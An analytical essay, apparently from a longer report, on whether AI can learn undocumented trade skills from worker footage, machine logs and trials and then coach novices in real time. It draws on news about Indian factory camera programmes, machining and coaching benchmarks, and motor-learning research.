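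The most direct way to capture knowledge that nobody has written down is to film skilled people. Robotics companies are buying first-person video from head-mounted cameras, which they call egocentric data. The Indian Express' *‘I’m working in my own grave’* describes Ashish Narayan, a technician in a Nagpur textile factory, whose camera recorded how he adjusted the tension on a loom and how he eased his grip while freeing a jammed machine to avoid damaging the thread. According to an estimate in Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers*, robotics laboratories will spend $1.5 billion to $50 billion over two to three years on 100 million to 1 billion hours of such footage. That is $15 to $50 an hour, and 100 million hours is a year's full-time work for about 50,000 people.

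Spandan Roy, a roboticist in Hyderabad, told Scroll that researchers note the movements of objects, the angles of the joints in the hand and the words people speak, and train robots on those. Video therefore captures the order of the steps, the worker's posture and how the workpiece looked at each moment, but not force. An employee of Objectways, a company that collects such data, gives an example in NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). A robot that learned to grip stainless steel plates, which are common in India, might use the same pressure on an American ceramic plate and smash it. The two grips could look identical on film. In Narayan's case, the camera records his fingers loosening, but not how hard they were holding or what he felt in the thread that made him ease off. Video also misses the heat of a bearing, the vibration in a handle and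 the smell of scorched insulation.

Objectways also has young men film themselves using handheld robot claws to screw bottle tops on and off about 100 times. These recordings show the job as a robot's gripper would do it, but the people making them are not the workers who have the trade skill.

Missing information about force matters less when an AI directs a human worker than when it controls a robot, because the worker applies the force by hand. The AI still has to know that there is a right amount of force and get a novice to find it.

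Many of the people filmed did not agree to it, or say they did not. In April 2026, a video of rows of garment workers wearing camera headbands went viral, and Scroll traced it to a Pearl Global factory in Gurugram, near Delhi. Workers there said nobody had asked for their consent. The executives who handed out the cameras had told them the purpose was to see what they did during their shifts and for how long. Egolab, the start-up behind the cameras, claims in its documents that it recruits volunteers, and its head of business operations told Scroll that it had obtained consent "in our own way". Truthout's *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements* reports that managers at another factory near Delhi said the cameras would show clients the quality of the stitching. The tailors pried the cameras open, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute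 clips of their hands and voices.

The practice seems to be widespread. Dagens' *Cameras strapped to factory workers’ heads*, which summarises a Guardian investigation, reports that workers at six factories in five Indian states received no separate pay for the footage. None of the seven technology firms interviewed said it had asked the workers directly. Some people do get an explanation and a fee. In Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026), a tailor says the company told her that a robot might one day take her job. It paid Rs 300 (about $3) an hour. "Doesn't feel okay", she said, but she readily accepted the money. Astha Kapoor, who studies technology and society at the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, told Scroll that footage of anonymous hands falls outside Indian law on personal data. She wants collective rights over it, because any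 harm will fall on workers as a group.

The dispute also affects what the cameras capture. One Pearl Global worker said he sometimes switched his off. A woman at a garment factory near Delhi told The Guardian that conversation on her sewing line became quieter. Egolab counted talking to colleagues as idle time in its sample report for employers, and no doubt much of it was. But some of it may be how new tailors learn which crooked seams the buyer will reject, and Collins thinks people learn that kind of standard only by taking part. The cameras will record less of this talk if workers think they are there to spy on them.

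### Machine logs and interviews

Sensors on the machine can record some of what a camera misses. Motor current shows how hard a tool is cutting, an accelerometer measures vibration, and a cheap thermometer measures temperature. However, these readings do not include the operator's reasons. A log may show that he slowed the cut at 2:40, but not that he had heard a squeal. Video with sound, synchronised with the log, might show that the two were connected.

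Factories already hold many records of this sort, at least for computer numerical control (CNC) machines, which cut metal by following a program. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy, a mechanical engineer who co-founded the company Amodo, suspects that the hard drives of the world's machine shops contain "an incredible RL dataset" of engineering drawings stored with the programs that made the parts.

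Theo Saville, who has tried to obtain such data, is less optimistic. He runs CloudNC, a London company whose AI software writes programs for CNC machines. In *Can AI help America make stuff again?* (Kahn, 2025), he says that every factory keeps its data to itself, and that neither machine makers nor software companies have it. Almost no manufacturer records the approaches that failed, so a saved program shows one approach that worked but not the ones that would have broken the tool. CloudNC therefore runs its own 15-person factory in Essex, where it collects data while making parts for paying customers.

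An AI could learn the reasons missing from the logs by asking the people who know them. Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who used to machine prototype parts for rocket engines, says in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (2025) that machinists don't write down every consideration behind a job because it would take far too long, not because they are keeping secrets, and that programmers don't explain every line of code for the same reason. An AI interviewer has plenty of time, and the factory's main expense would be the expert's hours.

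A general question tends to get a general answer, though, and experts leave out whatever seems obvious to them. Karvonen's article suggests a better method. He asked several AI models to plan a machining job, and their mistakes provoked him into writing a long appendix of things a machinist knows. For example, he warns that a standard spot drill (a short, stiff drill that starts a hole in the right place) would hit a nearby shoulder of the part before its tip reached the centre of the hole, a problem he had run into himself. An AI could deliberately show experts a flawed plan and record their objections. That should bring out a good deal of relational tacit knowledge, but not facts that the experts themselves don't know matter, like the length of the lead in the TEA laser.

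### Learning by trial

Somebody has to experiment to learn those facts. Reinforcement learning has worked well in programming, where a computer can run the code and score it within seconds. In physical work, the signal is often late or faint. Karvonen's examples are badly applied waterproofing, which shows up years later as rot, and a defect that slightly raises a part's failure rate.

Small differences in quality also take many trials to see. Suppose a process scraps 2% of its parts and the AI suspects that another setting would halve this. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, it must make about

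n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

parts at each setting, where p₁ and p₂ are the two scrap rates. With 0.02 and 0.01 this gives about 2,300, or 4,600 parts in all. The whole test would scrap only about 70 of them, but at two minutes a part it would occupy one machine for more than six days. A hundred identical machines could finish it in about an hour and a half. Measuring each part's diameter, instead of just passing or failing it, would usually cut the number a great deal. No such shortcut helps much when one trial is a wafer that takes weeks to go through a fab.

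A bad trial can also damage the machine. Karvonen says he caused thousands of dollars of damage in his early years, which he considers normal, and lost tens of thousands in revenue because he worked slowly while learning. A single mistake can easily cost hundreds of thousands. An AI that tried settings as freely as it tries moves in a game would be expensive to train.

Learning in simulation avoids the scrap that physical trials produce. Karvonen grants that existing software simulates most CNC operations accurately, but many other manufacturing processes have no good simulator. A simulator also contains only the physics its programmers thought to include. If the popular account of Fogbank's missing impurity is right, a simulator built from the makers' records would have predicted that the bad batches would work.

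### Karvonen's brass part

Karvonen's test, published in April 2025, shows what AI systems had picked up by then without any of this special effort. He asked the leading models for a detailed plan to make a small brass part on a CNC mill, which moves a spinning cutter over a fixed workpiece, and a lathe, which spins the workpiece against a fixed tool. He thought most machinists in a prototype shop would consider the job routine.

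Most of the models misidentified the part's features, missing the flat surfaces cut into its round body or reporting nonexistent holes that ran along its length. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one attempt out of four, so only its plans were worth checking for physical sense.

They failed that check too. Gemini's most common suggestion was to clamp the part by one end, machine some features, then rotate the whole clamp to reach the others. But the clamp was covering the place where the last hole had to go, and it still covered it after turning. Gemini also ignored the danger that the part would bend or vibrate. For a bar of diameter d, held at one end, a sideways force applied at a distance L from the clamp bends it by an amount proportional to

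L³/d⁴

so a long thin bar bends very easily. Machinists take special care once the length is more than three times the diameter, and here it was more than ten times. When Karvonen raised the problem, Gemini suggested a tailstock, which supports the free end of the bar. This is the textbook answer, but pressure from a tailstock can bow a bar this slender. His own method would be to start with brass three-quarters of an inch thick and cut it down to the final three-sixteenths in one deep pass. The tool then always works next to metal that is four times as thick, and by the formula 256 times as stiff. Mentors teach the trick, although it contradicts the usual guidelines.

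Karvonen concluded that AI would automate much office work but leave many physical jobs largely untouched for some time. The models seemed to him like someone who can "parrot textbook knowledge" without understanding it.

### Later machining tests

Andy's experiment is the closest to a repeat. He gave models from 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, engineering drawings of two parts and asked for a complete sequence of lathe operations for each. A program scored each sequence on 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks. The models could sometimes plan the simpler part, but none produced a fully working plan for the harder one.

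The models did much better than Karvonen's at holding the work. Andy offered them a bar that was big enough to contain the part but left only 5 mm for gripping it and cutting it off, and every model identified the problem every time. They were worse at planning for later steps. When turning the outside of a part, for example, a machinist cuts a couple of millimetres past its length to leave room for cutting it off cleanly. Most of the models, though not Gemini, failed at this kind of planning more often than not. The models also sometimes left out the tailstock or read one diameter as another, and asking them to check their plans did not raise the scores. A model that includes the tailstock in one plan and leaves it out of the next has the information but doesn't use it reliably, and more recordings of machinists may not fix that. The marking scheme also gave credit for using the tailstock,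 so it didn't test whether a model would depart from the textbook when it should.

AI models are still weak at reading drawings. The best model in *LED-BENCH* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, answered about 59% of questions on mechanical drawings correctly, though the test did not include OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra.

An AI can skip the drawing if it has the designer's three-dimensional computer model of the part. *MillBill* (2026) tested this on 100 parts in simulated cutting. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote its own code to work out the cutter's movements, left 94.3% of the target surface within 0.1 mm of the design. The MillBill system reached 97.4% with a much smaller language model, which chose the operations, tools and speeds while conventional geometric software did the rest. That software reached 97.0% on its own by following standard shop practice, so the language model's knowledge of machining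 added less than half a percentage point.

Those percentages are shares of a part's surface, and a part with 3% of its surface out of tolerance may well be scrap. The simulation also removes whatever metal the cutter passes through without modelling how the metal bends, so Karvonen's brass bar could score perfectly in simulation and still be ruined by chatter on a real machine.

CloudNC was already selling software for part of this work when Karvonen published. The software had taken eight years to develop. In June 2025 an Indiana maker of aircraft parts told Kahn that the software had programmed a part in seven minutes, and that a human programmer then spent fifteen minutes refining the result. Programming the part normally took an hour and a half. The company lets its operators use the software only if they have experience producing a part on their own.

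Karvonen's description of the models is out of date. Some now plan simple parts successfully, and the geometry is close to being a software problem. But none of these tests repeats his brass part or measures whether a model understands how metal behaves under a tool, which is what made that part hard. The tests also cover only planning. Lee thinks fabs still need people to fix machines, and success at planning a part is weak evidence that an AI could find out why a pump has stopped.

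### Copying what one system learns

An AI's owner can copy whatever it does learn, because the skill is stored in a file, and every copy has that skill as soon as somebody starts running it. Training each new CNC programmer takes years. When CloudNC's founder was a student, his university told him he would need five years of training before he could touch its idle CNC machine.

If teaching an AI the information for a trade costs F, and teaching one person costs c, teaching the AI is cheaper once the trade needs more than F/c people. For example, if the recordings, interviews and scrap cost $10 million and training a worker costs $100,000, the AI breaks even at 100 workers, leaving aside the cost of running it. A developer would therefore be willing to spoil castings for a year to learn a trade that employs half a million people.

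Copies of an AI can also pool their experience. A technician who spends a career in one plant sees that plant's faults, while an AI working in a thousand plants could see the faults in all of them. This would require the owners to share their data, which Saville says they don't currently do.

Some knowledge is of little use outside the shop where it was learned. If a particular welding machine runs hotter than its dial indicates, the AI has to learn that in the shop that uses it. A method like Intel's Copy Exactly, which keeps plants as alike as possible, would let an AI apply more of what it learns in one plant to the others. Mistakes spread in the same way. A wrong setting in a shared model could spoil the same part in every factory that uses the model, whereas an apprentice who picks up a bad habit spoils only his own work.

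An AI also cannot copy physical skill into the workers it directs. It can give each worker the best available instructions through her earpiece on her first morning, but she still has to do any practice the job requires herself.

### Rare faults and small trades

Routine work will be on record first, because there is so much of it. Suppose laboratories collect 100 million hours of video and spread them evenly over 10,000 tasks. Each task gets 10,000 hours, or about five working years. If a certain fault turns up once in ten working years, the chance that the cameras catch it even once is

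1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39

and the one clip may show a man looking at the machine and going to fetch somebody else. Real collections will be far less even than this, since the footage from India shows a great many people sewing and packing.

There are ways around the shortage. Sensors can stay on a machine for decades, much longer than anyone will wear a headband. Engineers can deliberately break a pump to see what happens, if they can spare it. An AI that understands how pumps work may also diagnose a fault it has never seen, as good mechanics sometimes do. This is the general learning Cotra hopes for, applied to the cases where practice is hardest to get.

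If only thirty people in the world make a seal or ceramic that chip factories need, a $10 million effort to teach an AI their trade would never save enough on training workers to pay for itself. It would pay for itself only if a shortage of the product were holding up something much more valuable, and a buyer may not discover that until the supply stops. Such a small trade has probably also produced fewer manuals and videos than welding has.

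A small trade's knowledge can disappear before anyone records it, as some of the knowledge of Fogbank did when the staff retired. Even in a trade as large as American machining, nearly 70% of the workforce is over 45. For a trade of thirty people, the easiest precaution is probably to interview all of them while they are still working. This might take a few days per person, but somebody first has to notice that the trade matters.

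## Watching the work and giving instructions in time

An AI that has learned a trade still has to apply that knowledge to the particular task a worker is doing. The hardware for this exists. *Vid2Coach* (2025), a system that turns how-to videos into live coaching, streams video from a cook's camera glasses to a computer running Google's Gemini model, which processes the video and gives spoken guidance. But to guide the work, the instructions also have to be correct and arrive in time.

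### From the camera to the next instruction

Every instruction depends on a chain of events. A camera or sensor records the work. The AI recognises which step the worker has reached, chooses an instruction and delivers it. The worker interprets it and acts, and the AI checks the result.

Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, built such a chain around the HoloLens 2, a Microsoft headset that draws graphics over the wearer's view. Their program holds a map of the steps in a task, and image-recognition software identifies the current one. A language model phrases the next instruction, which a synthetic voice reads aloud. If the worker does a step out of order or takes too long over it, the program starts a conversation to find out whether something is wrong. The 12 people who tried the system rated its clarity at 3.42 out of 5 but the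 relevance of its answers at only 2.67, so it seems easier to produce a clear sentence than one that fits what the worker is doing.

A head-mounted camera records roughly what the worker faces, but her hands often cover the exact place where the tool meets the work. It also cannot record the back of a joint or the threads inside a nut. As in the factory recordings, force is invisible, so a turning wrench looks much the same whether the nut is gripping or the whole bolt is spinning with it.

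If the AI then misjudges which step she is on, it may give a correct instruction for something she has already done. Even when it has the right step, it has to judge how much to tell her. *Visual Information as a Conversational Resource in Collaborative Physical Tasks* (Kraut, Fussell and Siegel, 2003) gives an example from a bicycle repair. A helper told a worker to fit the rails of the seat into a groove, the worker asked how they could possibly fit, and the helper then suggested loosening some nuts. The first instruction was correct but left out a step that the helper had not thought to mention, a small case of Collins's mismatched saliences.

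A worker needs experience to follow an instruction such as "tighter". An experienced mechanic knows roughly how tight a given bolt should be, partly from having snapped a few. A novice may stop too soon or strip the thread. Giving her a number doesn't help much either. A torque of 10 newton-metres takes a pull of 50 newtons on a 20-centimetre wrench, but she probably can't tell a pull of 50 newtons from one of 80. A torque wrench that clicks at a preset value solves this. Almost any adult can follow the instruction "pull until it clicks", and the AI can listen for the click.

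Checking the result matters more than it might appear. Suppose the camera view, the recognition, the choice of instruction, its delivery and the worker's interpretation each go right 98% of the time, independently of one another. Then about one instruction in ten goes wrong, since

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

and a job with 30 instructions has only about a 5% chance of containing no mistake. Improving every stage to 99% would raise that to 22%. If the stages stayed at 98% but a check after each instruction caught and repaired nine mistakes out of ten, the chance of finishing with no mistake left would be about 75%.

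### Steering by voice

People speak at about 150 words a minute, so the ten-word instruction "Slow down and bring the torch closer to the plate" takes about four seconds to say. A torch moving at 5 millimetres a second travels 2 centimetres in that time. A person typically begins to react to an unexpected sight within about a quarter of a second, so a trained welder who sees the weld pool change can start to correct it before the torch has moved much more than a millimetre.

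The total delay D before a spoken correction takes effect is

D = a + w/2.5 + r

where a is the time the AI needs to see and decide, w is the number of words and r is the worker's reaction time, all in seconds apart from w. If the AI needs one second, a ten-word correction has a delay of about 5.25 seconds.

A late correction can be worse than none. Suppose the woman's torch rises and falls in a regular wave that repeats every P seconds, and she perfectly cancels the error that the AI saw D seconds ago. As long as D is less than half of P, the remaining wave has a height of

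2 sin(πD/P)

times the original. This is an improvement only if P is more than six times D. Ten-word corrections can therefore reduce only a wobble that takes more than half a minute to repeat. With a single word, such as "lower", the delay falls to 1.65 seconds and the limit to about ten seconds, but a beginner's hand wobbles much faster than that.

Real wobbles are less regular, and an AI can anticipate some errors, though it cannot predict every twitch of her hand. It might warn her before she starts that the plates will be hotter near the end of the joint and that she should speed up there.

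A five-second delay does no harm when the work can wait. In one of the bicycle repairs, a helper positioned a part by saying "down a little more", watching the worker move it, repeating the instruction and then saying "right there". This works because a bicycle part stays where somebody leaves it. But if the woman holds the torch still while she listens, the weld pool grows and may burn through the plate. Spoken instructions can therefore guide her from one step to the next, or through a movement she can stop halfway, but not through a continuous one.

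Other signals are faster. A sensor on the torch could control a vibration on her wrist or a tone that rises as she moves too far from the plate. If the sensor responds in 0.05 seconds, the total delay is about 0.3 seconds, and the signal can help with wobbles that repeat every two seconds or so. The large AI model would only set the target beforehand, because consulting it about each movement would take too long.

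An overlay drawn on the worker's view can also show her where to go before she gets there. She can follow a dot that moves along the joint at the right speed, and an arrow shows her which of two nuts the AI means. But a graphic may cover the weld pool or draw her eyes away from it. With any of these signals, she still has to move her hand by the right amount.

### Bicycle repairs with a remote expert

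Experiments with human experts show how much a knowledgeable director can achieve through such a link. Kraut and colleagues asked 60 students to attach the seat of a ten-speed bicycle, adjust its front brakes and fit its front derailleur, which moves the chain between the front rings. Every student had an illustrated repair manual displayed on a tiny screen worn in front of one eye. Some worked alone with the manual, while the others could also talk to an expert in another room, who answered questions, pointed out mistakes, and asked if all was well when a student had been quiet for a minute.

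The students with an expert took 7.5 minutes per repair on average, compared with 16.5 for those working alone. The expert's help also raised the quality of the repairs from 51% of the available points to 79%. *Collaboration in Performance of Physical Tasks* (Kraut, Miller and Siegel, 1996), the first report of this experiment, reports that 93% of the students with an expert finished all three repairs, compared with 62% of the others. Mechanical skill one standard deviation above average saved a student only 2.4 minutes, much less than an expert's help did.

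This is good evidence for the guidance premise, at least for work that divides into steps. Everyone had the manual, so general written instructions were not enough to produce the gain. It came from advice that suited the moment, from facts the brief manual left out, or from both, and the experiment cannot separate them. The conditions also favoured the students, who could pause the repair to ask a question and most of whom owned a bicycle. Even so, the pairs lost about a fifth of the quality points, which could matter in a brake repair.

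Some of the pairs also shared video from a camera above the student's eye, while others had only sound. To the researchers' surprise, the video had no measurable effect on speed, quality or the number of repairs finished. But experts with video offered more help without being asked, and their students described what they were doing less often, about 40 times per session compared with 55 in the sound-only pairs.

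The poor equipment may explain part of this. According to the 1996 report, the picture was too coarse for close-ups and lagged when the student moved. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell call the results of video studies mixed in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (2004), but conclude in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* (2013) that seeing a common workspace improves performance. Still, the students with only a voice link did about as well as those with video. An AI that sees badly might therefore give useful directions if the worker can describe what is in front of her.

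Some things are hard to describe, though. A field roboticist interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) could not get help from ChatGPT with a faulty robot because she could not describe how it moved.

In a second experiment, Kraut and colleagues had each of 25 students do one repair with a helper beside them, one with help over video and one with help over audio alone. The repairs took 9 minutes with the helper present and 13 minutes with either kind of remote help. Pairs also made fewer remarks when working side by side, averaging 80 compared with 138 over video and 123 over audio.

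The conversations suggest why. A helper in the room could point, while a remote helper had to describe the derailleur as something hanging off the left of the bicycle. One remote helper said in frustration, "If I could point to it, it's right there". The camera often missed parts lying on the table, so the student had to move his head until the helper could see them. Small movements were also hard to see on video. One remote helper had to ask, "Loosening or tightening or what?", while a helper in the room noticed that a student trying to tighten a part was loosening it.

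An AI could avoid some of these difficulties with a wider camera and arrows drawn on the worker's display, so it might recover part of the four minutes.

Nine of the twelve helpers in this experiment were not experts. They had done the repairs once as workers and had watched a training video, yet their pairs were not detectably slower than those with an experienced mechanic. With so few pairs, a moderate difference could easily have been missed. But the result suggests that directing a simple repair requires little knowledge beyond the procedure, provided the director can notice when the worker has made a mistake.

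### Current AI in the director's place

AI models are still poor at noticing errors. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 473 videos of people cooking, exercising and handling equipment. At selected moments, a model received the preceding minute of video and the conversation so far, and had to say something useful or stay silent.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best balance between speaking too often and too seldom. Based on figures from Liu and colleagues, it missed about 35% of the interventions it should have made and spoke at about half of the moments when it should have kept quiet. They report that it missed 22%, but this appears to be a share of all the test moments, including those that called for silence. It scored 33 out of 100 for giving the next instruction, 20 for pointing out an error and 23 for correcting one. In one video, a man making a pizza in a mug needed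 a warning about his measuring spoon, but most of the models that spoke moved on to the next ingredient.

The test gave each model a correct record of the earlier conversation. When the models had to rely on their own earlier remarks instead, they missed many more interventions. But an AI had written the reference remarks from notes on each video, so a model could lose marks for sensible advice that differed from the reference.

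The people in recorded videos also cannot respond to advice. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second AI to play the user in a simulated kitchen, a simulated flat or a copy of a phone's settings menu. The simulated user makes planned mistakes, such as skipping a step or serving raw food, and changes what it is doing if the assistant is persuasive. The assistant succeeds if the user finishes within roughly twice the time an error-free run takes. The table shows the percentage of tasks that users finished in time with four of the assistants.

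| Assistant | Phone settings | Cooking | Cooking with real delays | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.3 | 57.1 | 31.8 | 14.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.4 | 40.2 | 28.4 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.7 | 60.9 | 33.1 | 15.6 |
| Muse Glimmer | 44.1 | 40.7 | 42.7 | 12.4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average over the three settings, 53.5%, but that figure depends heavily on the phone menus, where nothing happens until the user taps the screen. No model scored above 16% on the household tasks, and such low scores across all the models may be partly due to the simulator.

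The column with real delays is the most relevant to directed labour. In the other cooking results, every reply arrived after the same short interval. For this column, Zheng and colleagues delayed each reply by the time the model actually took, while the cook carried on working. Gemini 4 Argon's success rate in the kitchen fell by almost half, and the share of cooks' errors that Claude Opus 5.5 identified fell from 86% to 64%. Some warnings arrived after the cook had made the mistake. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, rose from the middle of the table to the top because the delays barely affected it, although fewer than 30% of its replies passed the judges' test of factual accuracy.

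These failures come from the assistant's understanding of the scene, its advice or its timing, and have little to do with manual skill. The simulated user can always carry out an instruction such as "put the pan on the stove", so the body premise holds by construction. The models were particularly weak at counting. When cooks asked how many times they had done something, Gemini 4 Argon was right 53% of the time and no other model was right more than 35% of the time. Such errors would cause problems in a job that involves giving a valve three turns.

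The simulated users talk to the assistant much more often than human players did in the same kitchen. In a study with 45 people, the benchmark's ratings of conversation quality matched the participants' preferences in 78.5% of comparisons, which supports the ratings more than it supports the success rates.

Models can improve at this work with training. Zheng and colleagues gave a small model 12 rounds of reinforcement learning in the kitchen, and its success rate on scenarios it had not trained on rose from 33% to 42%. But it identified fewer errors than before, possibly because the scoring penalised false alarms. Faster computers would shorten the delays. Current models still perform well below the bicycle experts, though, and neither benchmark includes anything as quick as a weld.

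### When to interrupt

A model that penalties have taught to keep quiet will miss errors, and one that speaks at every doubt will be a nuisance. If a needless interruption costs c and an error that nobody catches costs L, the AI should speak whenever the probability of an error is greater than

c / (c + L)

If an interruption wastes ten seconds and an error wastes ten minutes, this comes to about 1.6%. An AI that followed the rule strictly could be wrong in most of its warnings, and the worker would soon ignore them all.

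People who do skilled physical work seem to want fewer interruptions than this rule would give them. Hou and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work in laboratories or in the field, in subjects from nuclear fusion to primate behaviour, and asked them to sketch an ideal AI assistant. Eight leaned towards passive help, given only when asked for. A materials scientist with 28 years' experience wanted a robot to raise its hand or flash until she touched it, rather than talk to her about what she had missed.

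Six of the twelve, including some of those eight, favoured a mixture in which the AI would speak up if they were about to make a mistake. A neuroscientist said that people in his laboratory commonly forget to switch on a recording system and so collect no data. He wanted a warning about that, but not a remark every 30 seconds, and he wanted to set the threshold himself.

These people already know what to do next, and they were imagining an assistant rather than using one. A directed worker on her first morning doesn't know the next step and can't ask about a danger she has never heard of, so passive help would serve her badly. After a few months in the job, she may well agree with the materials scientist.

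Some workplaces would also have to change their rules before an AI could watch. A fusion laboratory in the study bans outside phones, laptops and paper notebooks because they might carry contamination. Another neuroscientist, who implants sensors in rats' brains, keeps phones out of his experiment room in case their signals interfere with his electrodes. Others cannot touch a screen because their gloves are covered in chemicals or cells. Speech suits them, but the headset would still have to be clean enough to bring in.

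The threshold formula also assumes that a mistaken warning wastes only a few seconds, which is true if the worker can see that the AI is wrong and carry on. The neuroscientist who implants sensors in rats worried that if he followed bad advice during surgery, he could lose ten hours of operating and the months he had spent training the animal. A directed worker is even less able to recognise bad advice than he is, so for delicate work the AI would need much higher confidence that there was an error before telling her to act.

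## What a worker's hands must learn by practice

A correct, timely instruction is useless if the worker cannot physically carry it out. The body premise is that workers can carry out such instructions without long practice. Most industrial work is harder than following "pull until it clicks", which almost anyone can do, and easier than playing a piano sonata, which no beginner can do just by following instructions. Research on motor skill, the ability to move accurately and quickly, gives some idea of where in that range the work falls.

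### Choosing a movement and making it

Jason Stanley is one of the philosophers who think that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013), which he later wrote with the neuroscientist John Krakauer, divides a skill into knowing what to do and motor acuity, the precision with which a person makes the movement she has chosen. A tennis coach can tell a pupil how to hold the racket and when to swing it, but the pupil gains acuity only by practising, as her strokes become smoother and vary less from one to the next. Acuity is a large part of what Collins calls somatic tacit knowledge.

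Stanley and Krakauer's main evidence is a new reading of a famous case. A patient known as H.M. lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery for epilepsy. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and he improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having tried it before. Many neuroscientists concluded that a motor skill doesn't require knowledge of facts. Stanley and Krakauer point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time. They also describe a later experiment in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only because somebody explained each tool again every day.

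An amnesic patient with an instructor closely resembles a directed worker. The instructor supplies the knowledge again each morning, and the patient keeps the acuity gained the day before. So one person can supply the knowledge while another has the acuity, as the proposal to replace skilled workers requires. But the patients still had to use the tools to get better with them.

Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, see an apparent contradiction in Stanley and Krakauer's argument that skill depends on knowledge. The argument first has to treat the two as separate kinds of thing, and so makes them independent. If that separation is a mistake, an AI might not be able to supply the knowledge in a skill and leave the rest to the worker. The amnesic patients are some evidence that the separation is real enough for practical purposes, at least with simple tools.

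Stanley and Krakauer attack the views of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who objected to the role they give to knowledge. He compared rules to training wheels, which a learner eventually has to set aside, and thought that learners who act only when they have a reason will stunt their own skill. Stanley and Krakauer answer that a tennis player who switches to a drop shot because of where her opponent is standing is still using knowledge. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, largely agrees with them. The dispute matters more for tennis champions than for directed workers, whom nobody expects to become experts. Neither side thinks a beginner can skip practice.

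### What practice changes

Shmuelof, Krakauer and Mazzoni (2012), in *How is a motor skill learned?*, measured acuity with a task that required curved wrist movements. People can become more accurate just by slowing down, so a lower error rate does not prove that they have become more skilled. The researchers therefore measured accuracy at several speeds and counted a change as learning only if accuracy improved across those speeds. It did, even though people had practised within a narrow range of speeds. The average path of the hand changed little. Most of the improvement came from smoother movements that varied less between attempts.

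The beginners, in other words, were already making roughly the right movement on average, but could not make it the same way twice. Statisticians divide error in the same way:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average attempt is from the target, and variance is how widely the attempts scatter around their average. An AI can correct bias by telling a worker that she holds the torch three millimetres too high, but it can't correct variance by instruction, because next time she may hold it too low. Manley, Dayan and Diedrichsen (2014), in *When Money Is Not Enough*, write that people reduce bias rapidly and that the essence of skill is to reduce the variability.

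Suppose a welding torch has to stay between 6 and 15 mm from the plate, and the AI has coached a novice until her average distance is in the middle of that range. If the distance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4.5 mm, the torch is out of range about 32% of the time. If practice halves the standard deviation, that falls to about 5%. Her average is in the middle in both cases, so an instruction to hold the torch higher or lower would put it out of range more often.

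She could also reduce the scatter by moving more slowly. Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019), in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*, describe experiments from 1979 in which Richard Schmidt and colleagues asked people to move a stylus quickly from one point to another. The scatter of the distances they covered was proportional to their speed. By that rule, a novice whose hand scatters twice as widely as an expert's could match the expert's accuracy at half the speed. Fitts's law, a well-tested formula for aimed movements, also suggests that precision need not cost much time. The time T to reach a target of width W at a distance A is

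T = c + k × log₂(2A/W)

where c and k are constants that researchers measure. Halving the width of the target adds the same k seconds each time, however small the target already is. A novice fitting connectors into sockets can therefore buy a good deal of accuracy with patience. A welder has less freedom, because the arc keeps heating the metal while she hesitates.

How long it takes to reduce the scatter depends on the movement, but early gains can come quickly. In *Fast and specific* (Gonda, Shkedy Rabani and colleagues, 2019), 66 people steered a cursor through a semicircular channel on a screen by moving one wrist. Some practised 270 times a day for two or three days, while others only took the tests at the beginning and end. To the researchers' surprise, the largest gains came after only about 20 attempts. The extra days of training further improved the movement people had practised,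 but gave them no detectable advantage when they traced the channel in the opposite direction or used the other hand.

Steering a cursor is much simpler than any trade, and the same researchers note that mastering a musical instrument takes years. Still, an afternoon of practice may be enough to learn a simple movement that a worker will repeat all week. The result is less encouraging for repair work, because if acuity is as specific in a workshop as it was on the screen, a welder who trained at a bench may have to relearn much of the skill when she kneels under a pipe.

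Imagining a movement only partly substitutes for making it. In *Mental practice promotes motor anticipation*, musicians' movements became less variable after mental practice, but physical practice had a stronger effect.

### The power law and the cigar makers

Psychologists often describe the effect of practice with a power law, like the one that fitted the falling number of defects in the car plant. If T(1) is the time a person takes at the first attempt, the time at attempt n is

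T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

The exponent b differs between tasks and people. With b = 0.32, chosen here for illustration, each doubling of practice cuts the time by about a fifth. The table shows how long a job takes with practice if the first attempt takes ten minutes.

| Attempt | Time for that attempt | Total time spent so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 4.8 minutes | 1.1 hours |
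| 100 | 2.3 minutes | 5.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.1 minutes | 27 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.5 minutes | 128 hours |

A worker who does only one job is more than four times as fast by the end of her first day. She needs most of the rest of the week to double her speed again, and about another two and a half weeks to double it once more. If the job comes up once a month, however, she needs more than eight years to reach her hundredth attempt. Workers therefore accumulate practice quickly on an assembly line but very slowly in maintenance.

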